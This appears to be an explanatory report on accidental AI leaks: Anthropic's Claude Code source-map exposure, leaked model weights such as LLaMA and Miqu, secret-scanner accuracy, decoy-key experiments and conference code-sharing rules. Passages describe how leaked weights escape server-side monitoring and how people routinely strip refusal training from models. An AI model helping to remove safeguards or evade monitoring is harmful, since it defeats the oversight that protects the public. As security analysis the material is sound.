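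Companies often "minify" JavaScript programs before publishing them, using software that removes comments and shortens names. This makes the programs smaller and much harder to read. To debug a minified program, developers use a source map, a file that links each part of it to the original code.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* reports that Anthropic included a source map in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, which it published on npm, the JavaScript registry. The map pointed to an archive of the original code that anyone could download from Anthropic's cloud storage. The archive contained about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of code. Within hours, people had copied it to GitHub, so Anthropic could no longer contain the leak by closing the original archive.

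Anthropic had made two mistakes. According to InfoQ, the software that runs Claude Code creates source maps by default, and nobody had excluded this one from the package. The archive that the map pointed to should also have been private, so that outsiders couldn't open it. Anthropic could easily have avoided the first mistake, since npm lets developers preview a package's contents or specify which files it may include.

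Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Roy Paz of the security company LayerX suggests in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) that someone took a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this. If Anthropic is right, its normal safeguards didn't stop the release of a source map, so telling employees to follow the procedure wouldn't be enough to prevent another leak.

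Anthropic should have known about the risk, because an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025. InfoQ mentions reports that the 2026 leak was the third of its kind.

### What the Claude Code leak did and didn't expose

The leak exposed the "harness", the software that gives a Claude model its instructions, lets it use tools and limits what it may do. It didn't include any Claude model's weights, and Anthropic said that it exposed no credentials or sensitive customer data.

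Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reports that the code contained dozens of features that Anthropic seemed to have finished but hadn't released, such as a mode in which the agent keeps working while the user is away. The code also included internal data on how models performed. One part of the program was supposed to stop Claude Code from mentioning unreleased models and other internal matters when it contributed to public projects.

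Opinions differed on how much harm this did. One commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that anyone determined enough could already read the minified code and the relevant instructions to the model in the published program. However, the original names and comments make the code far easier to understand. This helps competitors copy the design, and it may help attackers look for gaps in the agent's defenses against malicious instructions in the web pages and files it reads. These reports appeared too soon after the leak to show whether any attacker benefited.

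### The Mythos draft and early model cards

Days before the Claude Code leak, journalists found a draft blog post about an unreleased Claude model among the nearly 3,000 files that Anthropic had left public through its website. According to Nolan, the draft called the model both "Mythos" and "Capybara". It described a new tier of model that was larger, more capable and more expensive than Opus, then Anthropic's top tier, and warned that the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks.

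The name Capybara then appeared in the Claude Code source. Paz took this as further evidence that Anthropic was preparing to launch the new model, but InfoQ reported that the name referred to a version of Claude 4.6. A codename can confirm that a company is working on something, but outsiders may easily misjudge what it is.

Competitors and the public learned about Mythos from the draft before Anthropic was ready to announce it, but the draft didn't give anyone access to the model.

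A model card could reveal an unreleased model. The developer usually has to write the card before the launch, and it describes the model's abilities, test results and risks in more detail than a blog post. If an employee uploads the card to a public website a day early, anyone who finds the address can read it.

Model cards can also expose credentials, as the Frisian student's did, but it is unclear how often this happens. Wiz counted working secrets in Markdown files but didn't separate model cards from other software documentation.

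## Model weights made public by mistake or against their terms

Leaked weights let outsiders run a model, whereas a draft announcement only tells them that it exists. Developers have lost control of weights, or come close to it, when recipients broke the terms they had accepted. People with access to a gated release have passed it on, and a customer's employee has posted a copy that the developer supplied for early use. Developers' own staff have also published too early by accident. A research team released a model before finishing its checks and then withdrew it, and employees made a folder public before the planned launch.

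### LLaMA, from 4chan to GitHub

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Researchers at institutions, government agencies and nongovernmental organizations could request access if they agreed to a noncommercial license, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Meta promised to decide case by case. The models had outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a comparison.

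A week later, someone on the anonymous message board 4chan posted a torrent, a link for downloading files from other people's computers. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) puts the first post at about 9:45 p.m. Indian time on a Thursday, which was Thursday morning in California, where Meta is based. CyberScoop puts it on the Friday, perhaps because the link spread widely that day. There are clock times only for the start and end of this sequence:

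| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 February | Meta opens applications for LLaMA |
| Thursday 2 March, about 9:45 p.m. Indian time | A user posts the torrent on 4chan |
| Friday 3 March | The link spreads across the internet |
| The next few days | Users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and someone proposes adding the torrent link to Meta's own GitHub page |
| The following week | Meta's first takedown requests become public |
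| Monday 20 March | Meta sends GitHub a notice about a repository for downloading LLaMA |
| Tuesday 21 March, 8:26 p.m. UTC | The notice appears in GitHub's public archive |

The last two entries come more than two weeks after the first post, so anyone who wanted the models had plenty of time to download them.

The person who posted the torrent hasn't been publicly identified. Futurism concluded that it was most likely someone with early access, since nobody else was supposed to have the files. That would make the leak a breach of Meta's terms. But a Meta spokesperson said in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", so the person may have obtained the files without approval. Either way, Meta hadn't published anything by mistake, and it defended its decision to share the models with researchers.

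The torrent also wasn't the only source of copies. In *A transcript of an interview I did for The Verge*, shawwn, who owns the repository in Meta's notice, says that their copy came from Facebook, not 4chan.

### What the takedown notices achieved

Vice reports that a user's GitHub repository went offline after one of Meta's early requests. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned people not to upload the weights.

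The best-documented takedown request is Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which a contractor sent to GitHub on Meta's behalf. Meta identified one repository in the notice and claimed that most of its forks also infringed its rights. Because the repository and its forks numbered more than a hundred, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 of them. GitHub groups forks together, which makes a leaked key hard to delete but allowed Meta to have the whole group taken down with one notice.

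However, those repositories probably held a program for downloading the weights, not the weights themselves. GitHub doesn't accept files larger than 100 megabytes in an ordinary repository, and even the smallest LLaMA model takes up about 14 gigabytes. Removing the repositories made LLaMA harder to find, but people who had already downloaded it kept their copies, and the torrent continued to work without GitHub.

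The notices may have done more to discourage companies than individuals. A business that built a product on LLaMA could expect to hear from Meta's lawyers, whereas a hobbyist with a copy at home had little to fear. (Meta's notice claimed copyright in LLaMA without explaining why copyright would cover numbers that a computer calculated.)

Hobbyists were soon running the models on modest hardware. Mondaq describes people running the largest version on a single Nvidia A100, a data-center chip, and the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook. It also mentions Alpaca, a Stanford variant that could run on a phone. Alpaca is weaker evidence of what the leak made possible, because university researchers could have applied to Meta for the weights.

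### Miqu, from an early-access customer

In January 2024 a model of unknown origin called Miqu began to circulate on 4chan. In most of the early tests that The Decoder describes, it equaled or beat Mixtral, the strongest open model from the French company Mistral. On one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4.

Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked the model, because the company was known for releasing models without announcing them, according to VentureBeat. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked the copy that reached 4chan. Mistral had built the model by retraining Llama 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA, so that it could start working quickly with a few selected customers.

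Mensch's explanation implies that the employee shared the model without permission, so this was a breach rather than an accident. But he also called it an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". The company had given copies to only a few customers, though each may have let many employees open the file.

The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets a developer recognize its own model. If Mistral gave each customer a different watermark, it could tell which customer the copy came from. Mensch didn't say whether the company found out this way. A watermark may deter customers who know about it, but it can't stop a copy from working once it is public.

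Mistral seems to have reacted more mildly than Meta. After someone uploaded Miqu to Hugging Face, a user reported the upload, and others argued about it in a discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*. One of them wrote that Mistral "seems to not care". This is one user's impression, but it fits Mensch's tone. Mistral also had less to lose than a company whose best current model had leaked.

### WizardLM 2, published before a required test

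In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2, a language model that anyone could download, and deleted it a few hours later because they had "accidentally missed" the required toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces abusive or hateful text. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face.

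This was an accident on Microsoft's part, and the people who downloaded the model did nothing wrong, because Microsoft was offering it to everyone. The mistake was in the timing of the release. The researchers had chosen the right files, so a scan for keys or stray folders would have found nothing wrong.

Microsoft released WizardLM 2 without the required toxicity test, but that doesn't mean the model was unusually toxic. If the company had tested it afterwards and found a problem, it would have had trouble telling the people who were using it, partly because it had deleted the original page, the obvious place for a warning or a corrected version.

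### Nemotron and gpt-oss, seen before launch

Nvidia released its Nemotron 3 Nano model on 15 December 2025, but Reddit readers knew about it slightly earlier. According to Winkler's *Innovative and almost completely open-source*, an Nvidia employee had accidentally uploaded a parent directory to Hugging Face, and a reader noticed.

A parent directory is a folder that contains other folders. If the student on the Frisian project uploaded the parent directory for the whole project instead of the folder inside it with the finished model, the early checkpoints would become public too.

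Winkler doesn't say whether Nvidia's folder included the model's weights. If it did, Nvidia lost little, because it was about to publish the weights anyway. Any harm would have come from other material in the folder.

The case of gpt-oss, a pair of open models that OpenAI released in August 2025, is even less clear. skadamat's *OpenAI Leaks 120B Open Model on Hugging Face*, a thread on the discussion site Hacker News, spread the claim that the larger model had leaked. Commenters disagreed about whether it was a leak, a mistake or a publicity stunt. OpenAI partly confirmed the story on its launch page, where a sample prompt addressed to the model includes the statement "some details about you have leaked onto the internet" and a question about how many "experts", or specialized parts, it has in each layer.

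That question concerns the model's design, which a small configuration file would reveal. It doesn't show that anyone obtained the weights early, so the gpt-oss case is a documented leak only of information about the model. There is no well-documented case from 2026 of a folder exposing weights before their planned release.

### Why withdrawal fails

Microsoft's model was online for only a few hours, but that was enough for copies to keep circulating because each download is a complete copy that doesn't depend on the original. Deleting the original stops new downloads from that page, but anyone who already has the files can upload them under another name. The developer then has to find each new copy and ask the site hosting it to remove it.

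A site can automatically block exact copies by comparing a short fingerprint calculated from each file. But people usually modify popular models, often by quantizing them, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. This makes the model much smaller and slightly less accurate. It also changes the file's fingerprint, so a filter for exact copies won't block the quantized version.

LLaMA shows how much difference quantization makes. At 16 bits, or two bytes, for each parameter, a model with 65 billion parameters needs 130 gigabytes. The approximate sizes at lower precision are:

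| Parameters | 16 bits each | 8 bits each | 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 13 billion | 26 GB | 13 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 33 billion | 66 GB | 33 GB | 16.5 GB |
| 65 billion | 130 GB | 65 GB | 32.5 GB |

Quantizing a leaked model makes it smaller, so more people can run it and it is easier to pass on. An A100 has at most 80 gigabytes of memory, so the people who ran the largest LLaMA on one almost certainly quantized it first. At 4 bits, the smallest LLaMA takes up less space than many film files. Miqu was already quantized when it leaked.

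In peer-to-peer sharing, people download a file from each other instead of from a website. A torrent divides the file into pieces and lists a fingerprint for each. Downloaders find others who have some of the pieces, download from several of them at once, and check each piece against its fingerprint. They also start sending pieces to newcomers before their own download is complete. There is no central copy to delete, and the file remains available as long as the people still sharing it have all the pieces between them.

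A popular leak is the hardest to contain because each downloader can become another source. But if a developer finds a misplaced checkpoint in its own repository and confirms from download records that nobody has fetched it, deleting it contains the leak. Withdrawing a model can also keep it away from casual users, who tend to download whatever a model hub shows them first. Even so, WizardLM 2 can effectively never be removed from the internet, as 404 Media says.

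### Why leaked weights are worse than a leaked key

A provider can revoke a leaked key because its server checks the key every time someone uses it. Someone running a model on their own computer needs only the weights and a program that can read them. No such check takes place, so the developer has nothing to revoke.

The developer also loses the safeguards that run on its servers. A company that offers a model online can screen requests and answers, keep records, limit how much each customer uses, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. If someone finds a way around the safeguards, the company can change them for everybody that day. These controls still apply to a thief using a stolen key, but not to someone who has the weights. RAND (2024), a research organization that studied how to protect weights, concluded that someone who has them can easily abuse a model "without restrictions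 or monitoring".

Other safeguards are part of the weights, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. A leaked copy would still have this training, but anyone who obtained it could remove it. People already do this to models that companies release openly. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. Many may be versions of the same few models, but the number suggests that removing safeguards is routine.

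Running a model is also far cheaper than making one. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that using such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). At that price, processing about 750,000 words would cost less than $5. The estimate covers only computing, and a thief would first need access to machines that can hold a very large model. But anyone who copies the weights gets the result of the training without paying for the data, failed experiments or computing time.

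The commercial damage from a leak fades as the developer builds better models, because the leaked weights stay the same. Meta released Llama 2 much more widely within months of the LLaMA leak, so the commercial loss can't have been large. But if a leaked model could help someone carry out a serious attack, it can still do so after better models come out.

A leaked key can lead to leaked weights. In a deleted fork, Wiz found a token that gave access to about 1,000 private models, whose weights could have leaked as a result.

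### Has an accident exposed a leading closed model?

No documented accident had exposed the weights of a leading closed model by early December 2026. A leak could have gone unnoticed, or a company could have kept one secret, but there is no public evidence of either.

In 2024 RAND counted one irreversible leak of a top model, and possibly a second, citing news reports on LLaMA and Mistral's Miqu. But people had deliberately spread both models, and neither fits the description of a leading closed model very well. Meta was already giving LLaMA to approved researchers, and Miqu was an older model that Mistral had given to customers.

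Accidents have exposed model weights, such as those behind links in arXiv sources and those of a private Microsoft model that Lasso downloaded with a leaked token. None of these weights are known to have belonged to a leading model.

The size of the weights is probably one reason the leading developers have avoided this. An employee can paste a key, which is a short string, into a notebook without thinking, whereas RAND notes that the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which makes unauthorized copying easier to notice. A developer that sells access to its model also has no reason to upload the weights to a public hub, so its staff have fewer chances to upload the wrong folder. These companies have exposed other files by mistake, such as Claude Code's source and Anthropic's draft blog posts, but those were small files that somebody was preparing for publication.

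News reports sometimes use the word "leak" for unauthorized use of a model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in April that outsiders had gained access to the restricted model, apparently by guessing where it was. They could use Mythos, but there is no indication that they obtained its weights. A company can shut off this kind of access once it discovers it.

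Theft is a separate and more likely risk for these companies. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews that found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for governments. Faisal's (2026) account, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, describes what such hackers might do but doesn't mention any weights they have taken.

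The only public claim from 2026 that a leading company's weights had leaked came from an anonymous Hugging Face page, which was online in November. The page described its files as an unfinished version of Anthropic's next large model. As evidence, it cited a codename from the leaked Claude Code source, but anyone could have found the name there since March, when that source became public. It also cited the consistency of the numbers in its files, but fabricated numbers can be made consistent too. The page listed only the first of 772 weight files and told visitors to be patient about the rest.

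Hugging Face's counter showed 5,846 downloads in a month. One file out of 772 isn't enough to run a model. The instructions for loading it included running the anonymous uploader's code, so anyone who followed them on a work computer put their employer's keys and files at risk.

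## Finding leaked credentials and making them useless

A provider can revoke a leaked key once somebody has found it, which is not possible with leaked weights. Scanning software now finds many keys soon after they appear in public, but a large share of those keys keep working, some for years.

### How a secret scanner works

A secret scanner first looks for known formats. Many providers start every key with the same few characters and follow them with a fixed number of random ones, so one pattern can match all of a provider's keys. *How Bad Can It Git?*, by Meli, McNiece and Reaves, uses strict patterns for 15 kinds of API key and four kinds of private key. Over 99% of the distinct strings that matched also looked random enough to be genuine.

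Many secrets have no such format. *Hey, Your Secrets Leaked! Detecting and Characterizing Secret Leakage in the Wild*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, describes a scanner called KeySentinel and a large collection of files for testing it. About 60% of the secrets in the collection had no distinctive structure. To find these, a scanner looks for a label such as "password" or "key" and examines the string beside it, which may be a real secret, a file name or a placeholder.

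Real keys are usually random, so scanners often check a string's Shannon entropy, which measures how varied its characters are:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the string that one character makes up, and the sum covers each different character. In "password", the letter s makes up two of the eight characters and six other letters make up one each:

H = −(2/8) log₂(2/8) − 6 × (1/8) log₂(1/8) = 0.5 + 2.25 = 2.75 bits per character

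If a string has 16 different characters, each character makes up 1/16 of the string, so H = log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A scanner with a threshold of 3 bits would discard "password" and keep the longer string.

Entropy is a crude test. It ignores the order of the characters, so the first 16 letters of the alphabet also score 4 bits. Even a random string can't reach 3 bits if it has fewer than eight characters, so a 3-bit threshold would discard every password that short. KeySentinel uses a threshold of 2.4 bits for strings of fewer than 30 characters. It splits longer strings into segments and requires 3 bits from each, because more varied text can otherwise hide a repetitive stretch.

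The word "password" would pass the lower threshold, and so would "YourString_is_not_a_TrueSecret", an example placeholder from Zhou and colleagues that scores 3.7. KeySentinel therefore also checks whether a random-looking string contains ordinary words. When the researchers removed this check, KeySentinel's precision (the share of its alerts that are correct) fell from 91% to 42%. When they removed the entropy check instead, it fell to 58%.

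### Judging a string by its context

Language models can help judge whether a string is a secret by reading the code around it, as a person would. Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025), in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, used patterns to find possible secrets, then gave a model each one with 200 characters of context. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall (the share of real secrets that a scanner finds) in a number from 0 to 1. GPT-4o scored 0.94 after seeing a few examples. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored 0.985 after further training. A company can run a model of that size itself instead of sending its code, and any keys in it, to somebody else.

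These scores are somewhat inflated because half the strings in the test were real secrets, compared with only about 15% of the candidates in the collection the researchers drew on. If GPT-4o made errors at the same rates on that collection, its precision would fall from 93% to about 72%.

Language models can also help find credentials that differ slightly from the format a pattern expects. In *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs*, Biringa and Kul (2025) used two small, older models to turn each string into a list of numbers, and another program used those numbers to sort the strings into eight kinds of credential. They report better results than earlier tools on a public benchmark.

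Searching whole files without a list of candidates is harder. When Zhou and colleagues had general-purpose models search 1,000 files this way, GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.41 and o1-preview 0.63. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, which would probably do better. But o1-preview was also much slower, taking about 20 seconds per file to KeySentinel's third of a second, which matters when scanning millions of files.

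### Why testing a key matters

Suppose a scanner examines a million strings, 100 of which are live keys. It finds 82% of the live keys and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other strings.

| | Strings | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Live keys | 100 | 82 |
| Everything else | 999,900 | About 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | About 1,082 |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, fewer than 8% of the alerts are real, because there are 10,000 times as many other strings as live keys. Someone checking the alerts by hand would have to check about 13 to find one live key. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which false alarms like these made developers lose trust in their scanners.

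Testing each flagged string with its provider would remove nearly all the false alarms. The scanner sends a harmless request that only works with a valid key, such as asking which account the key belongs to. If the provider accepts it, the key is live. The scanner doesn't need to read any of the owner's data. Testing can't find the 18 live keys that the scanner never flagged.

Real results are, if anything, worse than the invented case. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, used TruffleHog to search about 10 million web pages for keys to 14 services. They got about two million matches, but only 1,748, fewer than one in a thousand, worked when tested with the provider. The rate depended heavily on the key's format. Tokens for the messaging service Telegram have an unusual structure, and 85% of those matches were live. Only 119 of the 1.9 million GitHub matches were live,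 because TruffleHog's pattern is broad enough to cover several kinds of GitHub token and so also matches parts of web addresses and other long strings.

However, GitGuardian (2026) reports that scanners can't test about 46% of critical secrets because providers offer no way to do it. Tests can also give wrong answers. Three providers apparently blocked the computers that Demir's team used for repeated checks, which would make a working key look invalid. Some researchers also object to using a stranger's credential even briefly, and Meli's and Zhou's teams both decided not to test the secrets they found.

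### How accurate are scanners?

Zhou and colleagues compared KeySentinel with six other tools on 1.8 million files from GitHub, the Python package registry PyPI, and apps that run inside the Chinese messaging service WeChat. The files contained 11,826 secrets that two experts had labeled by hand. These are the results for KeySentinel and three widely used tools:

| Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
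| KeySentinel | 91% | 82% |
| Ggshield, from GitGuardian | 73% | 15% |
| Gitleaks | 27% | 58% |
| TruffleHog | 2% | 11% |

To reach 91% precision in the invented case, a scanner could raise only about eight false alarms in a million strings.

KeySentinel's makers also built the benchmark and chose their thresholds by experiment, so an independent team might find a smaller lead. Its precision held up when they checked random samples of its other results by hand. Its recall is less certain because the experts labeled only strings that at least one of the six existing tools had flagged. Secrets that all six failed to flag don't count as misses, so real recall is probably lower for every tool in the table.

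TruffleHog scores very poorly on the benchmark, but the benchmark counts strings that appear to be secrets, whether or not they work. Setting TruffleHog to report only live keys greatly reduces false alarms, though it will still miss any key it doesn't recognize.

A correctly identified secret may also no longer work. Zhou and colleagues scanned seven code repositories at an IT company, with its permission, and found secrets in all of them, although the company had banned storing secrets in code. They asked the repositories' owners about 104 of these secrets, and 38 still worked.

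### What scanners miss

A scanner that identifies keys by their format can't recognize a new provider's keys until someone adds that format. This is a particular problem in AI, where new services appear often. Wiz lists more than 20 kinds of AI key that other scanners often miss, including keys for Perplexity and Weights & Biases. It advises new services to share their key formats with scanner makers.

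Encoding also hides keys. About a third of the live keys in Demir's study were in a form that a computer can easily decode but a plain text search would miss. Zhou and colleagues tested KeySentinel on scripts that their authors had scrambled. It found 280 additional secrets in the unscrambled versions, but only 48 of them in the scrambled originals. Some people scramble keys to avoid detection. One developer who replied to Demir's team had published a key on purpose and tried to hide it from scanners.

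Logs are easy to overlook because developers tend to think of them as output, not as part of the project. KeySentinel flagged 2,772 log files, including a debugging log with a token in it that a developer had published inside a Python package. But it skipped files larger than a megabyte, in line with other tools' recommendations, and logs can easily exceed that.

A scan of the source code also misses keys that are added only when the code is built. Most of the live keys in Demir's study were in JavaScript files, and at least 62% of those were in files that a build tool had assembled from smaller ones. A build tool can replace a variable's name with its value, so a key that the developer kept out of the code can end up on a public web page. One company mistakenly put "PUBLIC" in the name of a variable that held a token, which made the tool include the token. The student on the Frisian project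 could make the same mistake when building a web page for the model, and a scan of the repository would miss the key.

### How quickly strangers try a leaked key

To measure how quickly leaked keys are used, researchers publish decoy keys, which open accounts with nothing valuable in them and record every use. For *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus put a decoy Amazon key in each of 75 private GitHub repositories and made the repositories public for between one minute and 12 hours. The first use came after six minutes, and most first visits came at around eight.

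Outsiders used the keys 139 times. In 134 cases they only checked whether the key worked. The other five uses came from one computer that tried to list the account's servers and databases. The checks may not have been innocent either, since 126 of them came from two addresses that kept returning for a day, as someone collecting working keys would do.

Codatus says a newly public repository stays undiscovered for six minutes. That claim is too strong, because a decoy credential records only when somebody uses it, and somebody may have copied it earlier. Codatus also has a reason to emphasize the danger, since it is developing a product that warns companies when a repository becomes public.

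Earlier experiments on GitHub agree that owners have only minutes. In 2020, Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* gave the time in its title, and Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later saw its decoys used within five minutes. Keys elsewhere tend to last longer. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports the fastest times from an experiment by Cybenari:

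| Where the decoy was | Fastest first use |
|---|---|
| npm, the JavaScript registry | Under 60 seconds |
| PyPI, the Python registry | 119 seconds |
| GitHub | 127 seconds |
| Pastebin, a site for sharing text | 50 minutes |
| A web server | 47 hours |
| Docker Hub, for container images | 6.9 days |

SANS Internet Storm Center saw the same contrast between GitHub and a website, and almost all the attempts to use its GitHub key came from a single company. In an undated test, Truffle Security recorded 43 uses of a GitHub decoy in an hour, two on GitLab, and none in 48 hours on Bitbucket, another code host. Truffle Security suggests the difference comes from how easily programs can monitor each site, since GitHub provides a live feed of new commits. It also notes that some scanners recognize and avoid decoys, so these experiments may miss the most careful thieves.

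None of these experiments put a decoy in a model repository, a training dataset or the source of a paper. If Truffle Security is right about monitoring, attackers may take longer to use a key leaked there than one leaked on GitHub, but relying on that would be risky.

### How long leaked keys keep working

According to GitGuardian, 64% of the secrets that were valid in 2022 still hadn't been revoked in 2026. GitGuardian sells a repeatable process for dealing with leaks, and it blames companies' lack of one.

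Demir's team searched older copies of the same web pages for the live keys it had found. On average the keys had been public for 12 months, and some for five years, which was as far back as the team looked. The 12-month figure isn't quite the average lifetime of a leaked key, because the sample contained only keys that still worked in late 2025. It left out most keys whose owners had revoked them quickly, but the full lifetimes of the keys it included will be longer than the team measured.

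Owners who remove a leaked secret usually do so within a day. When Meli and colleagues tracked newly leaked secrets on GitHub, about 6% disappeared from the current files within an hour and 12% within a day, but 81% were still there after 16 days. Releasing a new version doesn't seem to prompt owners to check for secrets either. Zhou and colleagues followed 3,280 Python packages through their updates and found that, of those with leaked secrets, 86% kept the same number from version to version and another 9% gained some.

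### Removing a key without revoking it

In May 2026, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had put passwords and cloud keys in a public GitHub repository. The keys gave high-level access to three of the agency's cloud accounts. The contractor had turned off the GitHub feature that blocks uploads containing secrets, and didn't respond to GitGuardian's warnings. The repository went offline soon after KrebsOnSecurity and a security consultancy contacted CISA, but the cloud keys worked for another 48 hours. CISA said it had no indication that anyone had compromised sensitive data.

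During those 48 hours, taking down the repository protected the agency only from people who hadn't yet seen it. Codatus' decoys show the same problem, as 38 of the 139 uses came after the repository was private again. Revoking a key disables every copy at once, which matters most when the key has spread from one dataset to another.

Many owners remove a leaked key without revoking it. Demir's team emailed the affected websites and then checked the pages and the keys every day for two weeks. The number of keys on the pages fell by 50%, from 1,405 to 706, but the number of live keys fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. Owners revoked 55% of the Amazon keys but only one Telegram token. Some may have thought removal was enough, and others may have used the same key in several programs and not wanted to break them. Removing a live key without revoking it can make things worse, because anyone who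 copied it can still use it, but a researcher who might have warned the owner will no longer find it.

The team had no comparison group of unwarned websites. But its historical data suggest that only about 10% of keys disappear in the first month after exposure, so the warnings probably caused most of the removals.

### Warnings that reach nobody

The owners of leaked credentials are often hard to warn. Demir's team sent 9,746 emails, trying several addresses for each website, but 58% bounced and only 70 people replied. Of the 53 who acknowledged the problem, 39 hadn't known about it. Zhou and colleagues sent 3,906 emails and received 205 replies, 12 of which confirmed that a secret still worked.

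Wiz got no response to nearly half of its reports to leading AI companies, and found that many of the companies had no official channel for security reports. Together the companies were worth billions of dollars, so they could have afforded to set up a reporting address and have someone monitor it.

Far more websites removed their keys than replied to Demir's team, so an owner who doesn't reply may still have acted. Those who reply may not understand the risk. The team found a GitHub token belonging to a developer of firmware (built-in software) for radio transmitters that control drones and toys. The developer said that the token could only read public code. When the researchers asked again, the developer checked, found that it gave full control of the repositories, and revoked it.

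Scraped credentials are even harder to deal with. Ayrey writes that emailing the owner of every live credential in Hugging Face's datasets wasn't realistic, and that most of the owners don't know what a training dataset is. Truffle Security instead warned the owners of the most dangerous keys and asked providers to revoke others in bulk, but many providers have no system for accepting a list of leaked keys.

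### Why providers hesitate to revoke keys automatically

A provider can disable a key without finding the right person to email, but few do so automatically, most likely because revoking a key immediately breaks every program that uses it, which may include a customer's website or payment system. Some keys are also public on purpose, and the provider can't always tell which.

According to Demir and colleagues, Google automatically disables service-account keys it finds in public, while Microsoft's Azure notifies the owner. Ayrey found thousands of live Google service-account keys in public datasets, so Google's system clearly doesn't catch them all.

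When GitHub reports an exposed key, Amazon attaches a "quarantine" policy that removes the key's most dangerous permissions but leaves it in place, so the owner has time to replace it. In Codatus' experiment, the quarantine arrived between 4.5 and nine hours after exposure, long after the first strangers had tried the keys, but it covered even keys that had been public for only a minute. Quarantine also depends on where the key leaks. ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024) describes a decoy key on GitLab that led to no alert or quarantine in a week.

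A quarantined key can presumably still pass a test that only checks which account it belongs to, so counts of "live" Amazon keys may include some that can no longer do much harm.

### Hugging Face's alerts and automatic revocation

Hugging Face issues its own tokens, but it also hosts leaked keys issued by other companies. It can only email a warning to the person who uploaded those keys. Ayrey says the share of people who act on these emails is "well short of 100%", and that this helps explain why so many keys in the datasets still worked.

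For organizations with an Enterprise plan, Hugging Face revokes its own tokens as soon as someone uploads one to a public repository or bucket. Other users get only the email. The live Hugging Face tokens in Ayrey's scan had not been revoked automatically, either because the account wasn't on an Enterprise plan or because somebody had scraped the token from elsewhere.

In July 2026, an intruder obtained several credentials used by Hugging Face's own services, and the company had to revoke and replace them. It hasn't explained why it limits automatic revocation to Enterprise customers. Revoking a token without warning could interrupt a small group's work, but a new token is free and takes a few minutes to set up. The group on the Frisian project has a free account, so if the student uploads a model card containing a write token, the token will work until somebody reads the email and revokes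 it.

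## Open-science norms and the security of frontier models

A university group and a company with a frontier model (one at or near the highest current capability) can leak a token in the same way. Conferences encourage the group to publish its data and code, while lawmakers and security specialists want the company to keep its weights private. Many researchers face both pressures, because companies with frontier models also publish papers, datasets and smaller models.

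### What conferences ask for

A reader who has only a paper can't easily tell whether a result comes from the new method, a lucky choice of test data or a bug. With the code and data, the reader can run the experiment again. These are the latest rules of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences:

| | Must authors share code? | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | No, but NeurIPS encourages it | Links that authors of accepted papers provide |
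| NeurIPS 2026, evaluations and datasets | Yes, if the main contribution is software for others to run | Datasets and required code of accepted papers |
| ICML 2026 | No, but it counts in the decision | Accepted papers as first submitted, with their supplementary files |
| ICLR 2027 | No, but ICLR encourages it | All submissions, even rejected and withdrawn ones, with any code attached |

The NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets has the strictest rules. Reviewers must be able to open the data without asking the authors for it, or NeurIPS can reject the paper without review. If an accepted paper's dataset isn't public in time, NeurIPS may drop the paper from its proceedings.

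NeurIPS (2026) allows gated data in the track only as an exception, when the restriction serves the public good, for instance by protecting sensitive medical data. The application process must be fast, open to much of the public and sure to last for many years. Authors may keep some test data private so that nobody can train a model on the answers, but the public part has to be the main contribution.

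ICML introduced its rule about original submissions in 2026 to make authors and reviewers more accountable, but the rule also makes a careless upload more serious. Suppose the student on the Frisian project accidentally leaves a key in the code package for ICML's reviewers. If ICML accepts the paper, it publishes that package. ICML doesn't take supplementary files with the final version, so the student can't substitute a clean package and can only revoke the key.

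If an author withdraws a paper from ICLR after the submission deadline, the paper stays on the public site and ICLR immediately adds the authors' names to it. Authors who want to show their code only to reviewers can post a link in a private comment once the discussion opens. An author who doesn't know about this option may attach the code to the submission, which makes it public.

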